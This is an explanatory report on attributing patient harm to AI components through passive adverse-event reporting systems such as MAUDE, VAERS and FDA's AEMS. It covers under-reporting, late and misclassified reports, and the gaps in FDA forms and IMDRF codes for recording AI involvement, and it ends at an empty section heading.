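# Attributing Harm to AI in Passive Adverse-Event Reporting Systems

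## Passive harm-reporting systems and the question of cause

A passive harm-reporting system collects reports from people and firms that have noticed harm and either choose to report it or are legally required to. The United States runs several. MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) holds reports about medical devices, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) covers vaccines, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots and other aviation workers. Government agencies read the reports for early signs of dangers that testing did not reveal.

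In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) include adverse event reporting among their eight principles for governing the most capable AI models. They reason that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so somebody has to find out about the harms that occur. But an *adverse event report* only records that a harm or malfunction occurred in connection with a product. It does not establish that the product was the cause, let alone that the cause was the *AI component*, meaning the part of the product whose output comes from a trained model, as distinct from its hardware, its other software and its user.

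In an invented case, a hospital runs software that examines head scans and moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's reading list. At 2:00 one morning, a man with a bleed has a scan. The radiologist does not open it until 5:00, and the man never recovers full use of his left arm. A nurse writes in a short report that AI triage software was in use, that the bleed was found after three hours, and that the man has lasting weakness.

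### Who files, and what prompts a report

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives device reports from manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes, all of which must report by law. Health professionals, patients and consumers also report voluntarily, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a manufacturer to report when it learns of information, from any source, that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report, and it must investigate the event and evaluate the cause.

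Hospitals have narrower duties. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives a hospital ten work days to report a device-related death to both FDA and the manufacturer. The hospital must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to FDA if it does not know who the manufacturer is. It does not have to report malfunctions. In the invented case, the hospital sends the nurse's account to the company that made the triage software. Unless the hospital volunteers a copy to FDA, FDA receives only the company's report about its own product. If the radiologist had opened the scan in time, the hospital would not have had to report the event to anyone.

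The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets a broad test for cause. A device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor in it, including through user error. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

"Malfunction" is harder to apply to AI. The term means a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label. Suppose the triage software is labelled as catching 90% of bleeds. A model that misses one bleed in ten performs as labelled, so its manufacturer could argue that no single miss is a malfunction. The injury test still applies when a patient has suffered serious harm, but misses that did no harm could go unrecorded.

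FDA receives over two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The agency's downloadable files hold 53,114 device records for 2000 and 2,888,001 for 2025. The number of records differs from the number of events because a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer can all report the same event, creating four records, while a single summary report can cover many events. FDA reviews every report it receives but cautions that reports alone cannot show how often an event happens or what caused it, according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

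VAERS dates from 1990. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, runs it jointly with FDA. Anyone can file a report, but health professionals must report certain events, and vaccine makers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention, according to the VAERS website. People file reports because something bad happened after a vaccination. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* states that the reporter need not suspect the vaccine and that a report does not mean the vaccine was the cause. CDC and FDA investigate further if a vaccine looks as though it might be associated with a health problem.

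NASA has run ASRS since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily and confidentially report situations they thought unsafe, whether or not anyone was harmed. Most reports describe errors and near misses, while accidents go to official investigators instead. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove the names and alert the FAA and the industry to hazards.

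A VAERS reporter needs only to notice an illness after an injection, while an ASRS reporter needs to have recognised a danger. A manufacturer or hospital with a duty to report to MAUDE needs some reason to suspect the device. The decision to file is already a rough judgement about cause, and the person making it may know very little about what the AI component did. Unlike the nurse, who knew that the triage software was running, they may not even know that AI was involved.

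### Why the threshold for reporting is low

Regulators deliberately keep the threshold for reporting low. Suppose the triage model fails on an unusual kind of bleed that appears in one scan in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 scans has less than a 10% chance of including even one such bleed. Once hospitals have run a million scans through the software, about 100 of these failures will have occurred, and if people report only one in twenty, the regulator still receives five reports of the same failure. If the rules required proof of cause before anyone could file, the regulator would probably receive none of those reports, because no single hospital would have seen enough cases to prove cause.

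The managers of VAERS openly chose to accept incomplete reports so as to capture as many as possible. *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Database Information*, an FDA page archived in 2008, gives the database's main purpose as early warning of events that pre-market testing did not detect. Device law makes filing less risky for firms because, as FDA notes, submitting a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

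The price is weak evidence, and the weakness begins with simple arithmetic. Leaving duplicates aside, the number of reports is a product of three quantities:

reports = uses × events per use × reporting fraction

The *denominator* is the number of uses, such as scans, patients, flights or miles, from which the reported events came. The *reporting fraction* is the share of real events that are reported. A regulator with 40 reports of late-read bleeds knows neither number. If the reporting fraction is 10%, there were 400 late readings. Over a million scans, that is one in 2,500, which might be tolerable, but over 100,000 scans it is one in 250. FDA lists under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use the device among its reasons for not calculating rates from device reports.

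The reports can provide a *signal*, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove cause. One way to find signals is *disproportionality*, a statistical comparison of the share of reports that mention an event for one product with the share for other products. It needs no denominator. If 30% of the reports on triage software mention a delayed diagnosis, against 5% of the reports on other imaging software, the difference should be investigated. Investigators may find only *confounding*, a false or distorted association that arises because a third factor affects both the use of AI and the outcome. For example, hospitals with long night-time queues have the most reason to buy triage software, and they would have more delayed diagnoses with or without it.

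In *active surveillance*, researchers follow a defined group of users or uses and count outcomes whether or not anyone reports them. For the triage software, they might take every head scan at twenty hospitals over a year, identify the bleeds from the final diagnoses, and measure how long each scan waited. They would have a denominator and would not depend on anyone's suspicions. They would still have to deal with confounding, and they would need a great many scans. In a study of 50,000, they could expect about five of the unusual bleeds, and they might not recognise those as a distinct problem unless they already knew to look. Passive reporting covers every hospital and can reveal problems nobody was looking for, which is why regulators keep it despite its faults.

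### Three questions in one report

The nurse's account combines three questions: whether harm occurred while the product was in use, whether the product caused it, and whether the AI component caused it. If the AI component caused the harm, then the product did too, but harm during use does not establish that either one caused it. The account is consistent with at least four different versions of what happened that night.

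| What happened | Harm during use? | Did the device cause it? | Did the AI component cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage was complete before the scan | Yes | No | No |
| A fault in the image-transfer software kept the scan from reaching the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model examined the scan and scored it as normal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model flagged the scan and the radiologist passed over the alert | Yes | Perhaps in law, since user error counts | No |

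To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the *AI state*, meaning whether the AI function was switched on and which model version was running at the time of the event. With that and the stored scan, the investigator can attempt a *replay*, rerunning the same model version on the same input to see what it produced and what a different output would have changed. If the replay scores the scan as a bleed, the transfer fault or the radiologist is a more likely cause than the model. If it scores the scan as normal, the model is the more likely cause, but the replay does not show why it made the mistake. One possible reason is *drift*, a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how they relate to the outcome, that can lower its accuracy. For example, the hospital might have bought a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data. One patient's record is unlikely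 to reveal such a change.

Even a complete record of an incident does not establish what caused the harm, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Here, *attribution* means the judgement that a harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely, if the AI component had been absent or had worked correctly. These two comparisons can lead to very different judgements.

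Suppose the model did score the man's scan as normal, and the scans it flagged for other patients went ahead of his. The radiologist opened his scan at 5:00, when the chance of lasting damage was 60%. Without the software, the radiologist would have read the scans in order of arrival and reached his at 4:30, when the chance was 57%. If the model had correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist would have opened it at 2:10, when the chance was 20%. The error therefore added 40 percentage points to his risk compared with a correct reading, but only three compared with having no software. The manufacturer can fairly argue that the man would have been almost as badly off in a hospital without the software, and the man can fairly argue that a correct reading would probably have saved his arm.

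Both comparisons are valid, and a regulator needs both. The comparison with a correctly working model helps determine whether the model has a fault that somebody should fix, and the comparison with no model helps determine whether hospitals are better off using it. The legal phrase "may have caused or contributed" does not specify a comparison, so two manufacturers could investigate identical events and soundly reach opposite conclusions about cause.

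### Where to find the device reports now

FDA is replacing the databases that hold these reports with the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it launched on 11 March 2026 (Fiscus, 2026, *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*). In its launch announcement, FDA said it receives about six million adverse event reports a year across all products and had processed them in seven databases, which cost roughly $37 million a year. AEMS is to replace MAUDE and most of the others. It also displays VAERS data, though CDC and FDA still manage VAERS together.

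The change does little to help determine whether a product caused a reported harm. The AEMS page carries FDA's usual cautions that the information in the reports is unverified, reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions, and cannot establish causation or rates. For vaccines, Fiscus, chief medical officer of the Association of Immunization Managers, points out that the reporting channels and duties have not changed, and that the new dashboard omits significant narrative and outcome details that CDC's search tool still provides.

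Device reports were due to move by the end of May 2026. In *eMDR System Enhancements*, FDA later set the date at 27 July, after a five-day outage, and told firms that the electronic format and destination address for their submissions would stay the same. The move alone therefore adds nothing to what a report can record about an AI component.

It is unclear whether the July switch from MAUDE to AEMS happened on time. On 28 July the MAUDE search page was still in service and did not mention AEMS. Three weeks later, the news firm The Capitol Forum was still using MAUDE for its *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026). The agency's open data feed for device reports, openFDA, showed an update on 8 September. On 21 September FDA's page for submitters still listed the switch as upcoming. That wording may be out of date, since FDA's running list of device announcements, *CDRH New* (2026),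 last lists an update to the page on 26 June. No item on that list up to 25 November announces that the move is complete. Firms may already be submitting to AEMS while the public still searches under the old name. "MAUDE" here means the device reports themselves, whichever database now holds them.

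## How harm goes unreported

Device reports in any database cover only harms that have gone through four steps. Somebody has to notice the harm, suspect that the product contributed to it, and file a report, which the manufacturer then usually has to pass on to FDA. A nurse who had never heard of the triage software would probably have blamed the three-hour delay on a busy night.

These steps split the reporting fraction into two probabilities:

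expected reports = uses × harm rate × probability of recognition × probability of filing

Recognition is the chance that someone both notices the harm and suspects the product. Filing is the chance that a recognised harm then reaches the regulator, so it includes the manufacturer's step. Because these chances are multiplied, the share of harms reported cannot exceed the smallest of them. If staff recognise only 5% of harms, a hospital that sends in every form on time will still report no more than 5%.

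Unreported harm can distort comparisons between devices. For example, hypothetical device A might be software that fails to flag some bleeds, and device B an infusion pump that sounds an alarm when it fails.

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 20 |
| Probability of recognition | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of filing | 20% | 50% |
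| Reporting fraction | 2% | 30% |
| Expected reports | 2 | 6 |

Device A harms five times as many patients as the pump but produces a third as many reports, so a regulator who ranked the two by reports would investigate the pump first. Both devices have the same number of uses, so knowing the denominator would not help. The regulator would need to estimate what fraction of each device's harms is reported. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied MAUDE reports on real AI devices and warned that the products with the most reports may simply have the most diligent manufacturers.

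### How much goes missing

Measuring a reporting fraction requires a second count of the same harms that does not depend on anyone filing a report. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had such a count for drug reactions. Each study used intensive data collection to find the reactions, and the review calculated the share that never reached the reporting system. The median was 94%, a reporting fraction of about 6%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so even without the extremes, the reporting fraction varied about ninefold, from 2% to 18%.

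In general practice, people reported serious harm more reliably, with a median of 80% of the more serious reactions going unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, however, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Studies that looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug found that 85% went unreported.

In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), Miller, McNeil and colleagues estimated the share of cases reported to VAERS for anaphylaxis (a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a rare nerve disorder). For each condition, they divided the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, an active surveillance system in which CDC and several health care organisations link vaccinations to patients' medical records. They also cite older estimates for other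 events.

| Event | Vaccine | Share reported to VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Seasonal flu, 2012–13 | 12% |
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal flu | 13% |
| Intussusception (a bowel blockage) | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Polio | Oral polio | 68% |
| Anaphylaxis | Pandemic flu, 2009 | 76% |

Severity explains part of the range, but not why people reported 13% of anaphylaxis cases after one flu vaccine and 76% after another. For the other five vaccines in the anaphylaxis comparison, the share lay between 13% and 27%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the 76% figure may reflect efforts to promote VAERS during the 2009 pandemic, when health agencies printed information about it on vaccination cards and states appointed coordinators to encourage reports.

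Military policy may have had a similar effect. Among men aged 17 to 44 who received the pandemic vaccine, VAERS captured an estimated 55% of Guillain-Barré cases in the armed forces and 15% among civilians. These estimates are based on five military reports and eight civilian ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Some of the study's other estimates are even weaker, such as the 64% of Guillain-Barré cases reported after the human papillomavirus vaccine, because the true rate used to calculate it comes from a single case among 2.8 million doses.

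The second count, which reports are compared with, can also miss harm, making reporting look more complete than it is. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (Callahan, Fries and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of 6,583 hip-replacement patients at Stanford. Software that read the doctors' notes found over six times as many complications as the coded parts of the records contained. If 10 complications had been reported, they would be 20% of 50 coded complications but only about 3% of 300 described in the notes.

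There is much less evidence for devices. Cooper and colleagues (2013) searched several databases for injuries and deaths linked to the da Vinci surgical robot over nearly 12 years. They found 245 incidents that had been reported to FDA, including 71 deaths, according to KFF Health News' *As Robot-Assisted Surgery Expands, Are Patients And Providers Getting Enough Information?* They also found eight cases in which reporting fell short, including five that nobody had reported to FDA. Five is a minimum, because the search could find an unreported complication only if it appeared in another database, so these figures can't show what share of incidents went unreported.

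Surveys of hospital staff suggest that many harms go unreported because no one files a report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) pooled 19 studies, all but one from India. About 94% of health professionals agreed that reporting device problems improves patient safety, but only 17% had ever reported one, and 42% did not know that a national reporting programme existed. This suggests that support for reporting is a poor guide to how much reporting takes place. The 17% is a share of staff, not of harms, so it cannot be used in the formula as the probability of filing.

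### Late and misfiled reports

Even when staff recognise a harm and report it to the manufacturer, the manufacturer's report may reach FDA late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports that FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022. The study compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of each event with the date FDA received the report. Manufacturers sent 71% of reports within the required 30 days, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates.

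BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the publisher's announcement of the study, puts the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That total includes the 685,094 reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. Of the 600,497 reports known to be late, 1,004 concerned deaths.

Late reporting was also uneven. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of devices, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class. Delay therefore distorts comparisons between devices as well as slowing the detection of problems. The manufacturer of an AI product may have replaced the model version before the FDA learns of the event.

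The study could not count reports that manufacturers had never sent. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, an investigation by the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of adverse event reports before it notified FDA. Anyone counting the reports FDA had received during those years would have thought the machines much safer than they were.

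A report that arrives on time can still be hard to find if it is in the wrong category. The reporter classifies each device report as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other", and FDA requires "death" if the cause of death is unknown or the device may have contributed to it. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) describes a search of MAUDE from the end of 1991 to April 2020. A language-processing program found 290,141 reports whose wording suggested a death or serious injury, of which reporters had classified 151,145 as deaths. The researchers read a sample of the rest and found that 23% described a patient who had died. That implies that about 31,552 reports of deaths were in the wrong category, or 17% of all the deaths the search identified.

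Deaths are the only category in which FDA routinely reviews every report, according to the paper, so a death misfiled as a malfunction is likely to get less attention. FDA says it reviews every report, but it may be using "review" in a looser sense.

The error rate also differs between devices. *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database* (Meier, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that reporters had misclassified 17.5% of patient deaths for Sapien 3, a replacement heart valve, and 24.7% for MitraClip, a clip that repairs a leaking one. A search of the death category would therefore miss a larger share of the deaths reported for the clip.

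### Why AI failures are harder to notice

When a pump stops, an alarm sounds or a screen goes blank, but when triage software misses a bleed and scores the scan as normal, the screen looks the same as it does for a normal scan. The radiologist finds the bleed when they reach that scan in the queue, and may have no reason to think about the software. If the patient recovers, nobody is likely to review the case.

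Hospitals often rely on people to catch an AI model's errors, but people are not very good at this, and they cannot report errors they miss. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI-written drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

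Staff and patients may also not know that AI is influencing care, as Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke Health's programme for evaluating AI, said at the same event. MedStar now lets staff indicate in its internal safety reports that AI may have been involved. Ratwani called this "a weak solution", because staff who notice a problem may blame something else.

In a survey by ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, 31% of 124 respondents had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample was small, and the survey may have attracted people who were already worried about AI. But most respondents were in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, so busy nurses are unlikely to be better at telling whether they have encountered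 such an error.

Clinicians who notice that a tool works badly may just stop using it. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of triage software that physicians find unhelpful and therefore ignore. The software has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so the physicians do not complain to the manufacturer, which then has nothing to send to FDA. Ignoring the software may protect patients at that hospital, but it does not warn other hospitals where staff still trust the software. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians abandon a tool without reporting the problem.

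A low number of reports can mean few harms or little reporting. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports from 2015 to 2019 under the product codes for software that is a medical device in its own right, out of 5.1 million reports on all devices. Those codes exclude software built into other equipment. In a 2026 conference talk covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a speaker named Harvey said that published post-market data make AI in radiology look "incredibly safe", while radiologists who use it see discrepancies in perhaps 5% to 10% of their imaging reports. His figure is an informal estimate, and he added that not all the discrepancies matter. If one in a thousand of them harmed a patient, a million scans would still produce 50 to 100 harms.

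### Over-reporting and surges

Some reports describe harms that the product did not cause. Babic and colleagues discuss a 2019 case in which a HeartFlow analysis, which uses AI to assess the heart's arteries, gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury but traced the error to an analyst, not the software. Babic and colleagues treat this as over-reporting. The legal test covers more than software faults, so the company may only have been following the rules, but it would be wrong to count the report as an AI failure.

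*Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by greater attention to a product rather than greater harm. A news story can prompt patients to connect an old illness with a device they had never suspected, and a lawsuit gives them and their lawyers a reason to report the connection. Some of these reports describe real harms that would otherwise have gone unreported, while others describe coincidences. Reports of harms that occurred over many years may also arrive within a few months, which would appear as a sudden jump on a graph of reports by date received.

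A surge of this kind is often hard to tell from a new danger. In *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023) found 4,994 MAUDE reports from the first ten months of 2018 on Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that had been in use since 2002. The total alone does not show how many of the injuries were recent or how many of the reports resulted from publicity.

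A low reporting fraction would do little harm to comparisons if it were the same everywhere. The ratio between the reports on two products is:

reports A / reports B = (harms A × reporting fraction A) / (harms B × reporting fraction B)

If the two fractions are equal, they cancel out and the ratio of reports equals the ratio of harms, whether people report 2% of events or 90%. The same applies to one product over time. Suppose a device harms 200 patients in its first year and people report 5% of the cases. The second year could go in several ways:

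| | Patients harmed | Reporting fraction | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Harm doubles, reporting is steady | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Harm is steady, publicity triples reporting | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Harm doubles, reporting halves | 400 | 2.5% | 10 |

Publicity increases reports more than a real doubling of harm does, and in the last row a real doubling does not show up in the reports at all. This could plausibly happen with an AI tool whose users come to trust it and check its output less. More errors would then reach patients, and fewer people would be in a position to notice them.

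The opposite change is already under way. Duke is introducing an AI flag in its patient safety reports, and ECRI has opened a channel for AI errors and is asking clinicians nationwide to use it. Both should raise the reporting fraction, as intended. But reports of AI errors will probably rise for a few years even if the tools do not get worse, and hospitals with a flag will appear to have more AI problems than hospitals without one.

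Even if the fraction of harms reported stays constant, a low fraction makes increases in harm hard to detect, because small counts vary by chance. If 2% of harms are reported, a rise from 100 harms a year to 200 would raise the expected number of reports from two to four. But a product that averages two reports a year will have four or more in about one year out of seven with no change in harm.

Regulators cannot safely apply one product's reporting fraction to a similar product. If regulators had assumed that people reported 13% of anaphylaxis cases after the 2009 pandemic vaccine, the share reported after seasonal flu vaccines, they would have overestimated the number of cases almost sixfold.

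Disproportionality avoids some of these problems because it compares shares of reports rather than totals. Suppose 5 of 100 reports on triage software mention a delayed diagnosis, the same 5% as for other imaging software. If publicity multiplies every kind of report on the triage software by eight, the share stays at 5%. But a news story about delayed diagnoses might multiply only those reports by eight, raising the share to 40 out of 135, or about 30%. That would be large enough to justify an investigation, although the software had harmed no more patients than before.

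## What a medical device report can say about AI

Manufacturers report events on FDA's mandatory *Form 3500A* (2025), which has seven pages and covers drugs as well as devices. The form has no box for whether a product contains AI, whether the AI function was on, or which software version was running. Anyone who wants those facts has to look for them in fields that FDA designed for other purposes.

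The regulation behind the form has the same gap. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the details a manufacturer must give if it knows them or could reasonably find them out. The list includes neither AI nor software versions. A manufacturer that omits a required detail must explain why and describe its efforts to obtain it, but it doesn't have to explain omitting details about AI or the software version. It must still describe how the device was involved and the nature of the problem, so a firm that knew its model had missed a bleed would struggle to justify leaving that out.

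| Field | Was AI present? | Was it active? | Was it at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | No | No | No |
| Brand name and product code | Sometimes | No | No |
| Device identifier | Sometimes | No | No |
| Narratives | If the writer mentions it | If the writer mentions it | If the writer mentions it |
| Device problem and component codes | No | No | A hint at most |
| Findings and conclusion codes | If the manufacturer uses an AI code | By implication | If the manufacturer uses an AI code |

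### The event and the device

The event type gives no information about AI. In the invented triage case the manufacturer would tick "serious injury", as it would for a broken infusion pump. A separate box near the start of the form distinguishes an adverse event from a product problem, and FDA's *General Instructions* (2025) tell reporters to tick both if a problem with the product may have contributed to the harm. A manufacturer that regards one missed bleed in ten as normal performance might tick only "adverse event", and the report would then describe a harm with no apparent fault in the product.

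The brand name and product code (FDA's code for the type of device) can suggest that a device uses AI. Someone who knows the market would recognise the brand name of a well-known AI triage product. But if a CT scanner uses AI to sharpen its images, the name and code identify only the scanner.

The hospital or manufacturer must also complete a separate form for each device it suspects. If the hospital blames its image archive for the three-hour delay, it will file a report on the archive. The triage software may appear only in a list of products that were in use at the time but not suspected, or it may not appear at all.

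Other boxes fit software poorly. The form has three options for the device's operator: a health professional, a patient or consumer, or "other", for which FDA gives a nurses' aide and an orderly as examples. Triage software reorders the reading list with nobody operating it. The form also has boxes for whether the device is available for evaluation and when the manufacturer got it back. A hospital can return a broken pump, but for triage software, a "yes" in the availability box does not show that the scan and model version needed to rerun the case still exist.

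The drug section has two boxes that the device section lacks. One records whether the event subsided after the patient stopped the drug, and the other records whether it came back when the patient resumed it. Equivalent boxes would be useful for some AI products. If an AI function in an insulin pump repeatedly gave too much insulin, it would help to know whether the overdoses stopped when the patient switched the function off. The boxes would be less useful for a single missed bleed, where replaying the case would be more informative.

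### The software version

The software version is most likely to appear in the *unique device identifier* (UDI), a code on the device's label. eCFR defines the UDI as having a fixed part that identifies the version or model and a variable part for details such as the batch or serial number. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the variable part to include the version number for stand-alone software that customers download or otherwise receive without packaging. A report on downloaded triage software could therefore identify the version if the manufacturer entered the full code.

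Many reports will not identify the software version. openFDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* cautions that some reports have no unique device identifier (UDI). FDA also removes the parts of the UDI that it cannot release, such as serial numbers, from the public copy of a report, and it is unclear whether version numbers remain. The special rule for stand-alone software does not cover software built into other equipment. For example, a scanner's serial number and 2019 manufacture date do not identify an AI model that the hospital installed last month.

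Even a correct version number may not identify the model and settings in use. Version 2.3 of a product could contain the same model as version 2.2 and differ only in screen layout. Two hospitals running version 2.3 could set different thresholds for flagging a scan, so a scan that triggers an alert at one might not trigger it at the other.

### The narratives

The form has two main spaces for free text, one for the reporter's description of the event and one for the manufacturer's additions. Only these fields can hold a full account of what happened: that the function was on, that the model scored the scan as normal, and that the radiologist relied on the reading order. FDA's instructions do not prompt anyone to include these facts. FDA asks for the patient's condition, treatment and outcome, any environmental conditions that may have mattered and, for a malfunction, enough detail to understand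 the circumstances.

Small differences in wording determine whether a search finds a report. The nurse wrote that "AI triage software" was in use. If the nurse had instead written that "the worklist did not move the scan up", a search for "AI" would miss the report of the same event.

Some of the most useful details may be available to FDA but not to outside researchers, because a firm may well regard its training data or alert thresholds as proprietary. FDA tells reporters to keep proprietary information out of the event description and, if it is critical, to put it in the fields for test results or medical history. FDA's list of what the public database displays includes neither field. FDA also removes trade secrets from the narratives it publishes.

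### The codes

Reporters also translate the narrative into codes, which let analysts count similar events without reading every report. The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes FDA. They fall into seven lists, Annexes A to G. According to FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes*, each FDA code corresponds to one IMDRF code.

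IMDRF (2026), a coding guide published in February, includes 20 worked examples. Example 20 concerns AI software that examines chest X-rays and flags suspected pneumonia for priority reading. The software failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. Doctors diagnosed the pneumonia late, and the patient deteriorated and went into intensive care. The manufacturer found that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and that the model had misclassified patterns common in COPD as normal variation. The problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

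| Annex | What it describes | Code when the answer is unknown | Codes in Example 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Device problem | A26 | False negative result (A090803) |
| B | Type of investigation | B21 | Review of event log (B24); analysis of information from the user or a third party (B15) |
| C | Findings | C21 | AI training or validation problem (C1010) |
| D | Conclusion | D16 | Cause traced to AI training or validation (D19) |
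| E | Clinical signs and symptoms | E2401 | Pneumonia (E0733) |
| F | Health impact | F24 | Misdiagnosis (F13); delayed diagnosis (F04); delayed treatment (F05); disease progression (F30); worsening of an existing condition (F07) |
| G | Component | G07003 | Computer software (G02008) |

Only two of the twelve codes are specific to AI, and both depend on the manufacturer's investigation. FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* requires manufacturers to enter at least one code from every list, but hospitals and importers use only Annexes A, E, F and G. Those four lists have no code that identifies a trained model as the cause, even if a hospital is certain the model failed.

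Annex A's code for software problems, A11 ("Computer Software Problem"), does not distinguish a trained model from any other program. IMDRF tells reporters to choose the most detailed term that fits, and the guide uses "false negative result" for the missed pneumonia, so Annex A probably has no term for an AI error. This makes sense because reporters are supposed to describe the device problem as people observed it, without speculating about the cause. A nurse can observe that software missed a bleed, but not that its training data were poor.

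IMDRF revises the lists every year. Its 2026 release notes show a modified A11 but no new terms in Annex A (IMDRF, 2026). The only new codes in Annex C are C1901 and C1902, and Annex D has none, so the two AI codes are older than this release. The four new component codes are all in the branch that contains parts such as balloons, catheters and tubes.

A new code takes a long time to come into use. FDA no longer adds codes at a manufacturer's request, so anyone who wants a more precise AI term has to apply to IMDRF. IMDRF received 380 requests for changes in the 2025 cycle and accepted 128, according to its *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update*. It published the results in March 2026, and FDA scheduled the new codes for use from October 2026. Firms with automated submission systems have until 31 March 2027 to adopt both these codes and the 2025 codes, so until then two firms may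 be coding identical failures from different lists.

### What Example 20 leaves out

The example is unusually favourable to the coding system because the manufacturer found the cause. Even so, its codes omit the version number, the update and the group of patients at risk. D19 applies whether the model had always been poor at reading the X-rays of COPD patients or the update had made it worse, so a regulator cannot tell from the codes which happened. Hospitals could return to version 2.2 that day if the update was responsible, but the manufacturer would need to collect new data and retrain the model if the weakness was older.

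The codes also don't record what the radiologist did or how quickly the radiologist would have read the X-ray without the software, so the codes cannot support either comparison needed for attribution. The narrative attributes the deterioration to the delay but gives no explanation of how the manufacturer separated the delay's effect from those of age and COPD. The two investigation codes refer to logs and information from the hospital, and neither shows that anyone replayed the X-ray through version 2.2 or a corrected model.

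Example 20 includes a clinical code for pneumonia, although the patient already had pneumonia when the software missed it. IMDRF tells reporters not to code conditions that existed before the event, and another of its examples omits a wheelchair user's paraplegia for this reason. Example 20's health impact codes record that an existing condition became worse, but someone who counted only clinical codes might think the device caused the pneumonia.

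IMDRF could fairly reply that the codes are for grouping reports and that details belong in the narrative. Its guide describes the Annex D terms as deliberately broad and notes that regulators may want more detail in the text. But even broad terms are little help to a manufacturer that cannot find the cause. It is also unclear which term a manufacturer should choose for drift, since the original training may have been adequate.

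The conclusion code "Cause Not Established" (D15) covers very different situations. IMDRF uses it for a defibrillator whose logs showed that it had correctly classified a patient's heart rhythm as one that a shock would not help, and for a dialysis machine that failed to sound an alarm, where the manufacturer received neither the machine nor its logs. The manufacturer had good evidence that the defibrillator was not at fault, but almost no evidence about the dialysis machine. An analyst who looked only at conclusion codes could not tell the two cases apart, though the findings codes do distinguish them.

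The public sees even less, because FDA's list of fields in the public database includes the device problem codes and the clinical codes, but not the codes for components, investigations, findings, conclusions or health impact. Of the twelve codes in Example 20, the public would see only "false negative result" and "pneumonia", which could also describe a laboratory test that had missed the infection. Unless the narrative mentioned AI, an outside researcher would have no sign that a trained model was involved, even though the manufacturer had reported this to FDA.

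### Complete but uninformative

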